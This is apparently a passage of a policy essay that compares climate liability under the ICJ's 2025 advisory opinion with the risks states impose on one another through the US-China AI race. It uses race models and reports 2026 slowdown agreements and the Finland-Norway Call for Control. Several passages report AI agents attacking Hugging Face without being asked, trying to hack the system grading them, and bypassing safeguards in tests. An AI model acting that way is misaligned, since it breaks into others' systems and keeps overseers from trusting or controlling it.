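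A better test is to suppose that everyone emitted at the same rate. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people emitted 17.5 tonnes, the American average in 2025, the world total would be 143 billion tonnes instead of 54 billion. At Vanuatu's rate it would be about 16 billion, and the planet would probably still warm, but far more slowly. More than half of Vanuatu's emissions are methane and nitrous oxide, which come largely from livestock, soils and waste, so people there could not cut emissions to zero without giving up ordinary farming. These emissions resemble what Steigleder calls F-risks, which people may impose because a ban would restrict their freedom too severely. Vanuatu's emissions are close to the level at which they would not weaken its complaint at all, and even if they count in full, about nine-tenths of the complaint remains.

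### The Court's answer to "many states did it"

In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they fail and cause significant harm. The Court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, and UNRIC's *Climate* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous. The opinion is not binding, though it carries weight with courts that hear later disputes.

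Some states had argued that the law can hardly assign responsibility to any one country for a harm that so many cause and so many suffer. In its opinion, the Court accepted that all states contribute to climate change, in very different degrees, and that the danger comes from the sum of their activities. But it held that a state can have a duty to prevent the harm even if its activity is insignificant in isolation.

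The Court described a duty of due diligence, which means that a state must use all the means at its disposal. A state does not breach this duty merely by emitting, or because the world warms despite its efforts. How much it must do depends on its wealth and capacity, so the United States must do more than Vanuatu, and China must do more as it grows richer. States with limited means still have to do something. The duty is graded in much the way that reciprocity should be.

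Private companies produce many of the emissions, and some states denied responsibility for those emissions. The Court replied that the wrongful act is a government's own failure to regulate, and that granting fossil fuel subsidies or exploration licences may amount to such a failure. A state can therefore be held responsible without proof that a company acted on its behalf. The same reasoning is the natural way to hold a government responsible for an AI company on its territory.

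The Court held that each injured state may separately pursue every state that broke its obligations. Scientists can calculate each country's current and past emissions. The Court also cited its 2022 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it had said that several actors may each be responsible for part of an injury.

The Court found that a state can be in breach without having caused any proven damage, because causation matters only when a victim seeks reparation. The victim must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" in two steps, first that the event or trend is attributable to human-caused climate change, and then how much of the damage is due to the state in question. The Court rejected both some participants' argument that nobody could ever trace climate damage to a particular state and others' argument that it should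 presume the link.

Suppose a cyclone does $100 million of damage in Vanuatu and scientists conclude that climate change added $20 million of it. A state responsible for 11% of emissions, half of them in breach of its duty, might owe $1.1 million. The Court offered no such formula and left each state's share of the damage to be argued case by case. It said the causal link is more tenuous than with a local polluter but not impossible to prove.

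The International Court of Justice classed the duty to protect the climate as one owed to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no damage may call on a polluting state to stop. Only an injured state can claim reparation for itself, but other states may demand that the polluting state compensate the victims.

The Court did not bar claims by injured states that emit greenhouse gases themselves. Doing so would have excluded every state, since all of them emit. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) treats the rejection of another defence as crucial. Some high emitters had argued that the climate treaties take precedence over general international law on what states owe and the consequences of failing to meet those obligations. The 2015 decision adopting the Paris Agreement states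 that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability, but the Court found nothing in the agreement that displaces liability under the ordinary rules.

The opinion gives victims less than Fletcher's theory would in one respect. The Court declined to consider harm from lawful conduct, so a state that took every measure in its power and still emitted heavily would owe nothing under the rules the Court described. This standard is close to negligence, whereas Fletcher's theory would give Vanuatu a claim even against a superpower that had taken care.

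Ten years earlier such an opinion seemed unlikely. *The Problem of Shared Irresponsibility in International Climate Law* (2015) described advocates of climate litigation between states as lawyers in search of clients, and warned that lawsuits might make governments more reluctant to sign agreements. The description is now out of date, but the warning is harder to dismiss, since the Court cannot make a large emitter pay, while a treaty might at least lead it to emit less.

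### A treaty from which every state gains

The American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach built a theory on that concern in their book *Climate Change Justice* (2010). Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*, sets out and criticizes their view. Posner and Weisbach want a treaty to require the emission cuts with the greatest net benefit to the world. They also want it to satisfy what they call International Paretianism, under which "all states must believe themselves better off by their lights" for having joined.

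Posner and Weisbach call the distribution of wealth between north and south unfair, but they doubt that a climate treaty is the best way to correct it. They also fear that demands for justice could wreck the negotiations, which would hurt poor countries most.

The two conditions can conflict, because the best plan for the world may leave some states worse off. Suppose a rich emitter can make a cut that costs it $10 billion and prevents $6 billion in climate damage to itself and $8 billion to an island state. The cut is worth making because it prevents $14 billion in damage altogether, but the emitter would lose $4 billion and so refuses. If the island pays it $5 billion, the emitter gains $1 billion and the island gains $3 billion. Posner and Weisbach accept that some of these side payments may have to go from poor states to rich ones.

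The obvious objection is that this makes the victims pay the polluters. Both states gain only relative to a world in which the emitter carries on as before. If the baseline were a world in which the island is safe, the emitter would be paying for every tonne. By starting from the status quo, Posner and Weisbach in effect give the emitter a right to pollute and let it sell that right to the people it endangers. A state can also charge more if it can do more harm and suffers less itself. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain has the same fault.

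Bernstein also argues that terms a state would accept only under pressure should not be made obligations. For some countries the negotiations concern their survival, and an island that pays to avoid going under water is under about as much pressure as a state can be. Bernstein draws on Rawls's late theory of international order and would have governments propose only terms they can justify to one another by a conception of justice all of them could endorse. Such a treaty could be more feasible as well as fairer, because Posner and Weisbach let each state judge for itself whether it gains, and many states may count an insulting bargain as a loss. Posner and Weisbach also argue that every state has a duty to join and not to free-ride, but Bernstein thinks their approach cannot supply that kind of moral argument.

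Posner and Weisbach are right that a just treaty does nothing for Vanuatu if the large emitters refuse it, and that Vanuatu's government might then be wise to accept a worse one. But this does not answer a weak state's complaint, just as a family's wise decision to pay a ransom does not show that the kidnapper was entitled to it.

It is harder to say how much polluters owe for past emissions. In *Climate Redress Revisited*, Waterhouse (2025) supports compensation from heavy emitters to the most vulnerable countries on the polluter-pays principle, but denies that past emissions alone justify reparations, which he reserves for serious wrongdoing. Countries adopted fossil fuels without knowing how they would affect the climate, so Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance applies well to that period. It does not apply after 1992, when governments signed a convention on climate change, or to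 AI developers, many of whom warned of catastrophe before they built their systems.

### Many small causes and one large one

Greenhouse gas emissions cause harm as they accumulate. If a state that produces a tenth of the world's emissions stopped emitting, yearly emissions would fall by a tenth. No single power station could ruin the climate, but one AI developer might cause a catastrophe alone.

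Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The annual chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one developer stops. Each developer imposes a small chance of the entire harm, whereas a greenhouse gas emitter almost certainly causes a fraction of the harm from climate change.

A state's size is a much poorer guide to the danger it creates with AI than with greenhouse gases. Tonnes of carbon dioxide measure a country's contribution to warming fairly well, but a laboratory with 2% of the world's computing power could build an AI system that escapes human control. It could not defend itself by pointing to its small share, as Vanuatu can with its emissions. That defence suits states such as Finland and Norway better, if they supply only a small part of what someone else's frontier system needs.

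Emissions also raise a different problem of proof. Their harm is already visible, and the difficulty is dividing responsibility for it among nearly 200 states. In an AI catastrophe, one developer might have caused all the harm, if anyone could still find out which. Before a catastrophe there is no damage to measure, only estimates of risk on which experts disagree widely, so the Court's rules on reparation would be of little use. Its rules on prevention would help more, because a state can breach its duty to prevent harm, and have to stop, before anyone proves damage.

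The difference between warming and AI risk is one of degree. Warming may push ice sheets or forests past a point where the damage accelerates, and AI risk is partly cumulative. When one developer cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, its rivals have more reason to cut theirs. A developer in a race therefore adds its own chance of disaster to the total and also raises its rivals' chances, so the five chances of 1% are not really independent.

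## The United States and China: can either complain of the other's AI race?

The United States and China endanger each other by letting companies on their territory race to build more capable AI. Under Fletcher's theory, neither government seems to have a claim against the other, just as neither of the two pilots does, unless one creates more danger than the other.

### The case that neither can complain

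If the Chinese government objects to the danger that American laboratories pose to people in China, Washington can reply that Chinese laboratories pose the same danger to Americans and that Beijing has the power to restrict them. If the danger is too great for Chinese people to bear, it is also too great for Beijing to impose on Americans. Beijing can make the same argument if Washington objects to the danger from Chinese laboratories.

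Each government also lets laboratories at home expose its own people to the danger, and so has in effect judged such a risk worth taking on their behalf. A government that accepts a 1% chance of disaster from its own companies can hardly call another 1% from abroad intolerable.

This last step proves less than it seems to, because a country's own laboratories bring it jobs, tax revenue and military strength in return for the danger, and foreign ones bring it much less. A government can therefore reasonably accept the risk from its own laboratories and still object to the risk from foreign ones. But it is badly placed to object if its laboratories also put other countries at risk, as those of both the United States and China do.

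### The American lead and the open Chinese models

The argument that neither country can complain holds only if they impose roughly equal risks on each other. American companies are three to seven months ahead, which increases the risk from the United States because they reach each dangerous ability first, before anyone has built defences against it. But being behind may increase the risk from China, if it skips safety tests to catch up.

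The best-known failure so far is American. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system grading them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he also reports milder incidents at his own company. Chinese companies may have had such failures without publishing them.

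If American laboratories impose a 3% risk on China and Chinese laboratories impose a 2% risk on the United States, the graded rule from the climate case leaves China a third of its complaint and the United States none. If the figures were reversed, the United States would keep a third of its complaint and China would keep none. Nobody can estimate the risks well enough to tell which case holds. China probably has the better claim to any remaining complaint, since the United States has about seven times its computing power and more capable models. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and the remaining complaint may be small.

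The two countries also release their best models differently. An American company that discovers its closed model can help with a pathogen can restrict access the same day, whereas a Chinese company cannot recall an open-weight model. This difference affects how likely the harm is and how long the danger lasts, so it belongs in the estimate of r(China→US). An American official might argue that it makes the Chinese risk different in kind, but the risks are of the same kind if we compare them by the harm they threaten, since both kinds of model threaten mass death. The added risk is partly offset because open models lag the closed frontier, which has given defenders some months to prepare. The division is not strictly national, since Amazon has also released an open model.

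Falling behind in AI is a separate harm from accidents, because a government with a large enough lead might be able to coerce its rival. The United States is currently more likely to gain such a lead, so China can complain of possible domination, and Washington cannot answer that complaint by pointing to the shared danger of accidents. But the complaint is not strong, because China also wants to lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that both governments have adopted policies to get ahead in the most advanced computer chips.

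### A careful programme and a fast one

An example with invented figures shows how little equality achieves. Two states, A and B, each run either a careful AI programme, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, or a fast one, with a 4% chance. The chances are independent, and a catastrophe from either programme would strike both states.

| A's programme | B's programme | r(A→B) | r(B→A) | Chance of a catastrophe |
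|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Fast | Careful | 4% | 1% | 5.0% |
| Fast | Fast | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |

The risk is reciprocal whether both programmes are careful or both are fast, although the danger is nearly four times as great when both are fast. Even a 40% risk from each would be reciprocal, because Fletcher's test puts no limit on the level of danger, as the stunt pilot example showed.

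The middle row is the only one in which either state has a complaint. B imposes on A a quarter of the risk that A imposes on B, so three-quarters of B's complaint remains. If B responds by speeding up, it loses that complaint, and the risk to its own people rises from 5.0% to 7.8%.

B might speed up anyway because it fears falling behind. Let a catastrophe cost each state 100 units and let falling behind cost 5. The expected losses are then:

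| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 2.0 each | A loses 10.0, B loses 5.0 |
| **A fast** | A loses 5.0, B loses 10.0 | 7.8 each |

If B is fast, A does better by being fast too, since it loses 7.8 instead of 10.0. If B is careful, A does better by staying careful. The situation is therefore stable when both states are careful or both are fast, and which of these occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

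If being ahead is also worth 5 units to the leader, a state that goes fast while its rival is careful loses almost nothing on balance, compared with the 2.0 it would lose by being careful too. Each state therefore goes fast whatever the other does, and both lose 7.8 when they could have lost 2.0. States that only fear falling behind could make an agreement that both would want to keep, but desire for the lead gives each a reason to break it.

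A racing government might say that the relevant community of risk is the racing developers, among whom a 4% risk is normal. Fletcher's remark about negligent drivers gives this some support. When both states are fast, the choice of community does not affect their claims against each other, because each state's own conduct sets the standard for what it may complain of. When A is fast and B is careful, A cannot use its own habits as the standard for B. A government also cannot present its most careful company as typical of the country, since r(US→China) includes the danger from every American laboratory.

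Two governments racing to develop AI cannot fairly accuse each other of racing, but either can still propose a limit that would bind both. A man who drives at 100 miles per hour can vote for a lower speed limit without contradicting himself, because he would have to obey it too.

### What two models of an AI race found

Stafford and colleagues, in a working draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied when rival states deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. In their model, two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the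 chance of a disaster that would hurt the two states alike, except at the third level, where the technology is perfectly safe.

A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. The winner of the race gets 0, and the loser gets a penalty between 0 and −1, whose size Stafford and colleagues call enmity. They therefore assume that a shared disaster is always worse than losing.

In this model, greater enmity never makes the race safer, and even modest enmity can make it dangerous. In a case close to one of the paper's examples, a well-understood version causes a disaster 1% of the time, and the less capable technology has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race at each attempt. Both states then wait for the perfectly safe version only if losing is at most 16% as bad as the disaster.

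Whether a gap between the two states makes the race more dangerous depends on how hostile they are and what the trailing state can do. If the trailing state is far behind, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. If it is hostile and its less advanced technology still has a decent chance of winning, it gambles. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the trailing state can then get the same performance from technology it understands better.

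China is three to seven months behind the United States, with capable AI models and a tense relationship with its rival, so it looks more like the laggard that gambles. If so, American export controls on chips could make the race more dangerous by keeping China slightly behind, though the model also implies that pushing China much further behind would make it safer.

Safer technology can also increase the danger. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if the chance of a disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Above that the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the chance from 18% to 16% could raise the overall risk, because the laggard would then deploy as well. This is a reason to limit how fast both states go, and not only to make each system safer.

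In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when a state would serve its own interest by ceasing to develop superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A pausing state can still win, but it moves more slowly. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, whereas a win by a pausing state is safe.

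A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let σ measure technological uncertainty, and let B = 0.15/σ, the advantage a racer gains in speed. A state does better to pause

- if its rival pauses, when C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1

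For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between the thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise, as in the example with fear but no prize. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, since neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

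A large lead changes the result. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1. The laggard keeps racing, even against a leader that pauses, until C reaches 3.7. At C = 2, for example, the leader would pause while the laggard raced. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome, although the American lead is probably not large enough to make victory 90% likely.

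Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to the two states' interests than critics assume. Their model shows that racing is not always the rational choice, but its figures are weak evidence about the United States and China. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers who disagreed widely, and the model treats a pause as free of risk. It also omits the option of continuing development with more safety work, which is closer to what most governments would consider. Two of the seven researchers behind the model are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

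Their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control relies largely on summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. American policy in 2026 fits that trend poorly, though the leaders of AI companies have moved closer to their view.

### The September slowdown and the two governments

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning of the threat to humanity (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026). Amodei's essay set out the plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer.

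Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of the versions of that agreement he offered, he thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. ABC News reports that he drew a comparison with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent.

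The plan would move both countries from fast programmes towards careful ones, so either government could propose it without hypocrisy. President Trump resisted a slowdown. On 29 September the largest American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not rule out later laws. At the United Nations that autumn, he rejected international governance of AI.

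Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears for humanity with Xi's more measured view that AI must develop under human control.

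The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

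An incident channel may help contain an accident, and human involvement in military decisions may prevent some wars. Neither limits how fast American and Chinese companies develop AI. Washington could hardly demand that Beijing impose a binding limit on Chinese companies while asking American companies only for voluntary restraint.

### Arguments for and against racing

The main argument for racing is that the world would be worse off if an authoritarian state got the most powerful AI first. In a January 2026 essay summarized by Semafor, Amodei urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He has kept this view while supporting a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because AI could do so much for medicine and growth. He also wants the United States to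 keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China.

Others oppose even a temporary halt by one side. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The institute cited the $53 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest in pursuit of superintelligence.

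The model by Stafford and colleagues also suggests that a careful leader might go faster to forestall a reckless laggard, since winning the race removes the laggard's chance to cause a disaster. But the laggard can reason the same way if it thinks the leader is the reckless one.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is the best objection to racing, because the more powerful its supporters expect AI to be, the more reason they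 have to fear losing control of the AI their own country builds.

Other critics doubt that the race is unavoidable. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also observes that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race. Roussel and colleagues cite Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that mutual restraint serves each state better because a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely.

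In the two-state example, if B is already going fast, A raises the total chance of a catastrophe from 5.0% to 7.8% by going fast as well. For an event that would kill 100 million people, that is about 2.9 million more expected deaths. To justify racing, A's government would have to believe that falling behind is worse than that, and that a somewhat slower programme would not keep it close enough to B. It may have good reason to avoid permanent inferiority, but much less reason to go as fast as it can.

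Even a sound argument for racing would show at most that racing is permissible overall. If American leadership would be better for the world, that might justify an American programme, but it would not give a person in China a reason to bear the risk. Likewise, Chinese officials may sincerely believe that the world would be better off under their leadership, but that would not give Americans a reason to accept the danger from Chinese laboratories.

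### "If we stop, they will not"

Governments and companies can also defend a race by saying that the rival leaves them no choice. In Fletcher's terms this is an excuse of compulsion, like the taxi driver's in *Cordas* when the gunman threatened him. The excuse succeeds only if the rival would not slow down, the threat is so serious that nobody could fairly expect a government to accept it, and the government did not create the pressure itself.

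It is not clear that either rival would refuse to slow down. Alibaba's plans show that a Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not how Beijing would respond to an offer of verifiable mutual limits. The autumn agreements show some willingness to talk. Verification is a serious obstacle, because a government that cannot check its rival's laboratories has reason to doubt any promise about them. That is a better reason to be cautious about signing an agreement than to develop AI at full speed.

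The leader in the race can slow down without stopping, though it has limited room to do so alone. Amodei argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up little strategic advantage. His company, Anthropic, has tested this on a small scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The best Chinese open model trailed by 93 days at the start of December, more than twice as long as a six-week delay. Anthropic also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up most of that lead if China did not match it.

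China is behind and has no lead to give up, so it can plead necessity a little more plausibly. But the taxi driver had seconds to act and faced death, whereas a state that is a few months behind sets its AI policy over years, with expert advice. Stafford and colleagues also assume that losing the race is less bad than a shared disaster. If they are right, a racing government risks the greater harm to avoid the smaller one. That may still be rational, as it is for B in the example, but most people who respond rationally to competition are not compelled to act as they do.

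The third condition is the hardest to meet because Fletcher denied the excuse to people who created their own emergency, and each government has helped create this one. The United States subsidizes chip factories at home, restricts chip sales to China and openly seeks to dominate AI. China has invested heavily in its own chips. Each programme adds to the pressure on the other government, so each government is both the driver and the gunman. If both could plead compulsion, nobody would be accountable for the 7.8% risk, even though they could reduce it to 2.0% by agreement.

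A programme can also continue after the threat that prompted it has gone. Stafford and colleagues recall that American physicists in 1942 worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that fear of a German bomb was partly why the work went ahead. Germany had surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. If a state uses a rival's progress as an excuse, the excuse should be checked against what the rival is doing now.

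Compulsion excuses at most the danger that a government could not avoid under pressure. It does not excuse skipping tests that would have taken a few days, or refusing to discuss limits. Ignorance is no better an excuse, since Basu reports that Anthropic itself warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Even if a state were completely excused because it was compelled to run its AI programme, the people endangered by the programme could still complain about the risk, just as the pedestrians in *Cordas* kept their rights. A state that pleads this excuse also concedes that racing is wrong. Officials who say "if we stop, they will not" usually mean that racing is right in the circumstances. That is a justification, and it needs the arguments about who should lead.

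### Governments and the people they endanger

Either government can answer the other's complaint with "you do it too" because both allow the danger. That answer fails against a complaint from a schoolteacher in Chengdu or a child in Ohio, since neither develops AI. A government's conduct does not make the danger reciprocal for the people it governs, just as it did not for the civilians whom each side threatened during the Cold War.

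Suppose two fathers drive recklessly towards each other, each with a daughter in the back seat, and collide. Perhaps neither father has a claim against the other for his own injuries, but each girl has a claim against both drivers. Some nineteenth-century American courts held a parent's carelessness against an injured child, but almost no one defends that rule now. A father can also bring the claim on his daughter's behalf, and the other driver cannot answer it by pointing out that the father was reckless too.

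A Chinese or American official can likewise speak for citizens whose complaint still stands. Reciprocity removes only the government's own complaint about risks to its power, its property and its standing as a rival. It therefore weakens the two powers' complaints much less than it first appears, because most of what a catastrophe would destroy belongs to people who impose no risk.

Voters have some responsibility for what their government allows, and engineers and investors in AI companies have more. A shareholder in an American laboratory is badly placed to object to a Chinese one. But many citizens have not endorsed the race even indirectly. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute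 campaigns for that position, so the exact figure should be read with some caution.

An American might want her government to race because she fears Chinese domination more than an accident. If the American programme makes her safer on balance, her complaint against Washington is weak. That would not weaken her complaint against Beijing, or the complaint against Washington of a neighbour who would accept a smaller lead in return for a safer programme.

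A government that speaks for its citizens is also responsible for its share of the danger they face. When both programmes in the example are fast, half of the danger to A's people comes from A's own programme. A's government can reduce that half without anyone else's agreement, just as the father can slow down before he complains about the other car.

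## Finland, Norway and other states that contribute a little

The United States and China can each answer the other's complaints by pointing to the other's laboratories. They cannot answer Finland or Norway this way, because nobody builds frontier AI there. Yet both countries have some part in the industry. Google runs a data centre at Hamina in southern Finland, Microsoft agreed in 2025 to rent computing capacity near Narvik in northern Norway, and the Norwegian state's savings fund owns shares in most large American technology companies. A leading AI-developing state might reply that such countries help create the danger they object to, or that they would create much more of it if they could.

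### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed the safeguards in tests and broke into real computer systems. Such cases were no longer rare, and Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 in ten evaluation runs.

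The Call makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
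- Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

The signatories want precautions and a say in the rules, which the pedestrian across the municipal border lacked. They do not ask anyone to stop or to pay. According to the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre added that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them.

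At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed the Call, counting the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Moldova. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The Call stayed open to other leaders.

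### What the signatories contribute

The AI industry can hardly do without the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's AI processors. The Dutch government decides which countries may buy the machines, and has refused to license sales to China since 2019.

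The United Arab Emirates provides money and computing power. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the four initial investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. That May, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The country also builds its own Falcon models, which are well behind the frontier.

Canada and France, which did not sign at the launch, contribute through their own model companies, Cohere and Mistral.

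Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns on average around 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. When the fund buys Nvidia shares from another investor, Nvidia receives no new money, so the fund probably adds very little to the danger. Norway does, however, profit when AI companies grow.

Moldova contributes almost nothing. Kenya's main contribution has been labour. In late 2021 and early 2022, workers in Nairobi labelled violent and abusive text for less than $2 an hour so that OpenAI could train a filter to block it. If that work affected the risk at all, it probably reduced it.

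### Is supplying a developer the same as imposing a risk?

Supplying an AI developer can impose a risk on other people, but asking how much smaller the danger would be without a supplier is a poor way to measure its share of that risk. Without ASML's machines there would be few frontier chips, and therefore much less danger from new models. The same is true of Taiwan's factories, electricity and the laboratories themselves. If we assigned each of them all the danger that would disappear without it, the total would be several times the actual risk. For investors, this method makes the share too small. If Abu Dhabi had stayed out of Stargate, other investors would probably have taken its place, so Abu Dhabi would be assigned none of the risk, and nor would any of the others.

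It seems better to ask who makes the decisions that create the danger. OpenAI, not ASML, decides how long to test a model and whether to give it internet access. American courts draw a similar line when they hold a woman liable for lending her car to a man she knows drives recklessly, but not the refinery that made his petrol. Knowledge also matters in international law. Under article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it.

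The Dutch government falls somewhere between the lender and the refinery. It licenses the machines one destination at a time, so it cannot treat the exports as ASML's private business. Its prime minister signed a document describing frontier AI as a serious risk to safety and security, so it cannot claim ignorance of the danger. But knowing that an industry is dangerous does not mean knowing that a particular customer is reckless, and the same machines make chips for phones and hospital scanners.

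Suppose, as in the earlier example, that American laboratories impose a 3% risk on every other country and Chinese laboratories impose 2%. Suppose also that a fair division attributes a tenth of the American figure, or 0.3 percentage points, to the Netherlands.

- Against China, the Netherlands has a complaint about a 2% risk and imposes 0.3% in return. By the graded rule, 85% of the complaint remains.
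- Against the United States, the Netherlands has a complaint about a 3% risk, a tenth of which it helped to create. Nine-tenths remains.
- Kenya has a complaint against the Netherlands about 0.3%, and since Kenya imposes nothing in return, all of it remains.

The second of these reductions comes from the Netherlands' involvement in the danger, not really from reciprocity. One pilot endangers the other without the other's consent, whereas Dutch machines endanger Americans mainly through laboratories that Washington allows to operate. The United States can hardly reply that the Netherlands put Americans at risk by selling them what they asked for. It can reply only that the Netherlands contributed to the danger. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished between silencing a critic by pointing out that he has done the same thing and silencing him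 by pointing out that he is involved in what he condemns. The reply to the Netherlands is of the second type, and it weakens the Dutch complaint much as a victim's share of the fault reduces her damages.

Companies such as Mistral and Cohere endanger other countries directly, but probably not by much. Someone who wants help with a weapon can already download a more capable Chinese model, and a weaker system is less likely to escape its operators' control.

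| State | Part in the danger | Effect on its complaint against a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that are very hard to replace, under government licence | A moderate reduction |
| United Arab Emirates | Money and computing power that others could probably replace | A moderate reduction, since the state chose to invest in faster development |
| France, Canada | Models some way behind the frontier | A slight reduction |
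| Norway, Finland | Sites for data centres and, in Norway's case, shares | A very slight reduction |
| Kenya, Moldova | Almost nothing | None |

These are rough judgements. A Dutch official could fairly argue that ASML's part is smaller than a tenth, and a Kenyan official that it is larger. But only a very large share would remove most of the Dutch complaint, and no plausible share would remove Norway's.

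### "You would race if you could"

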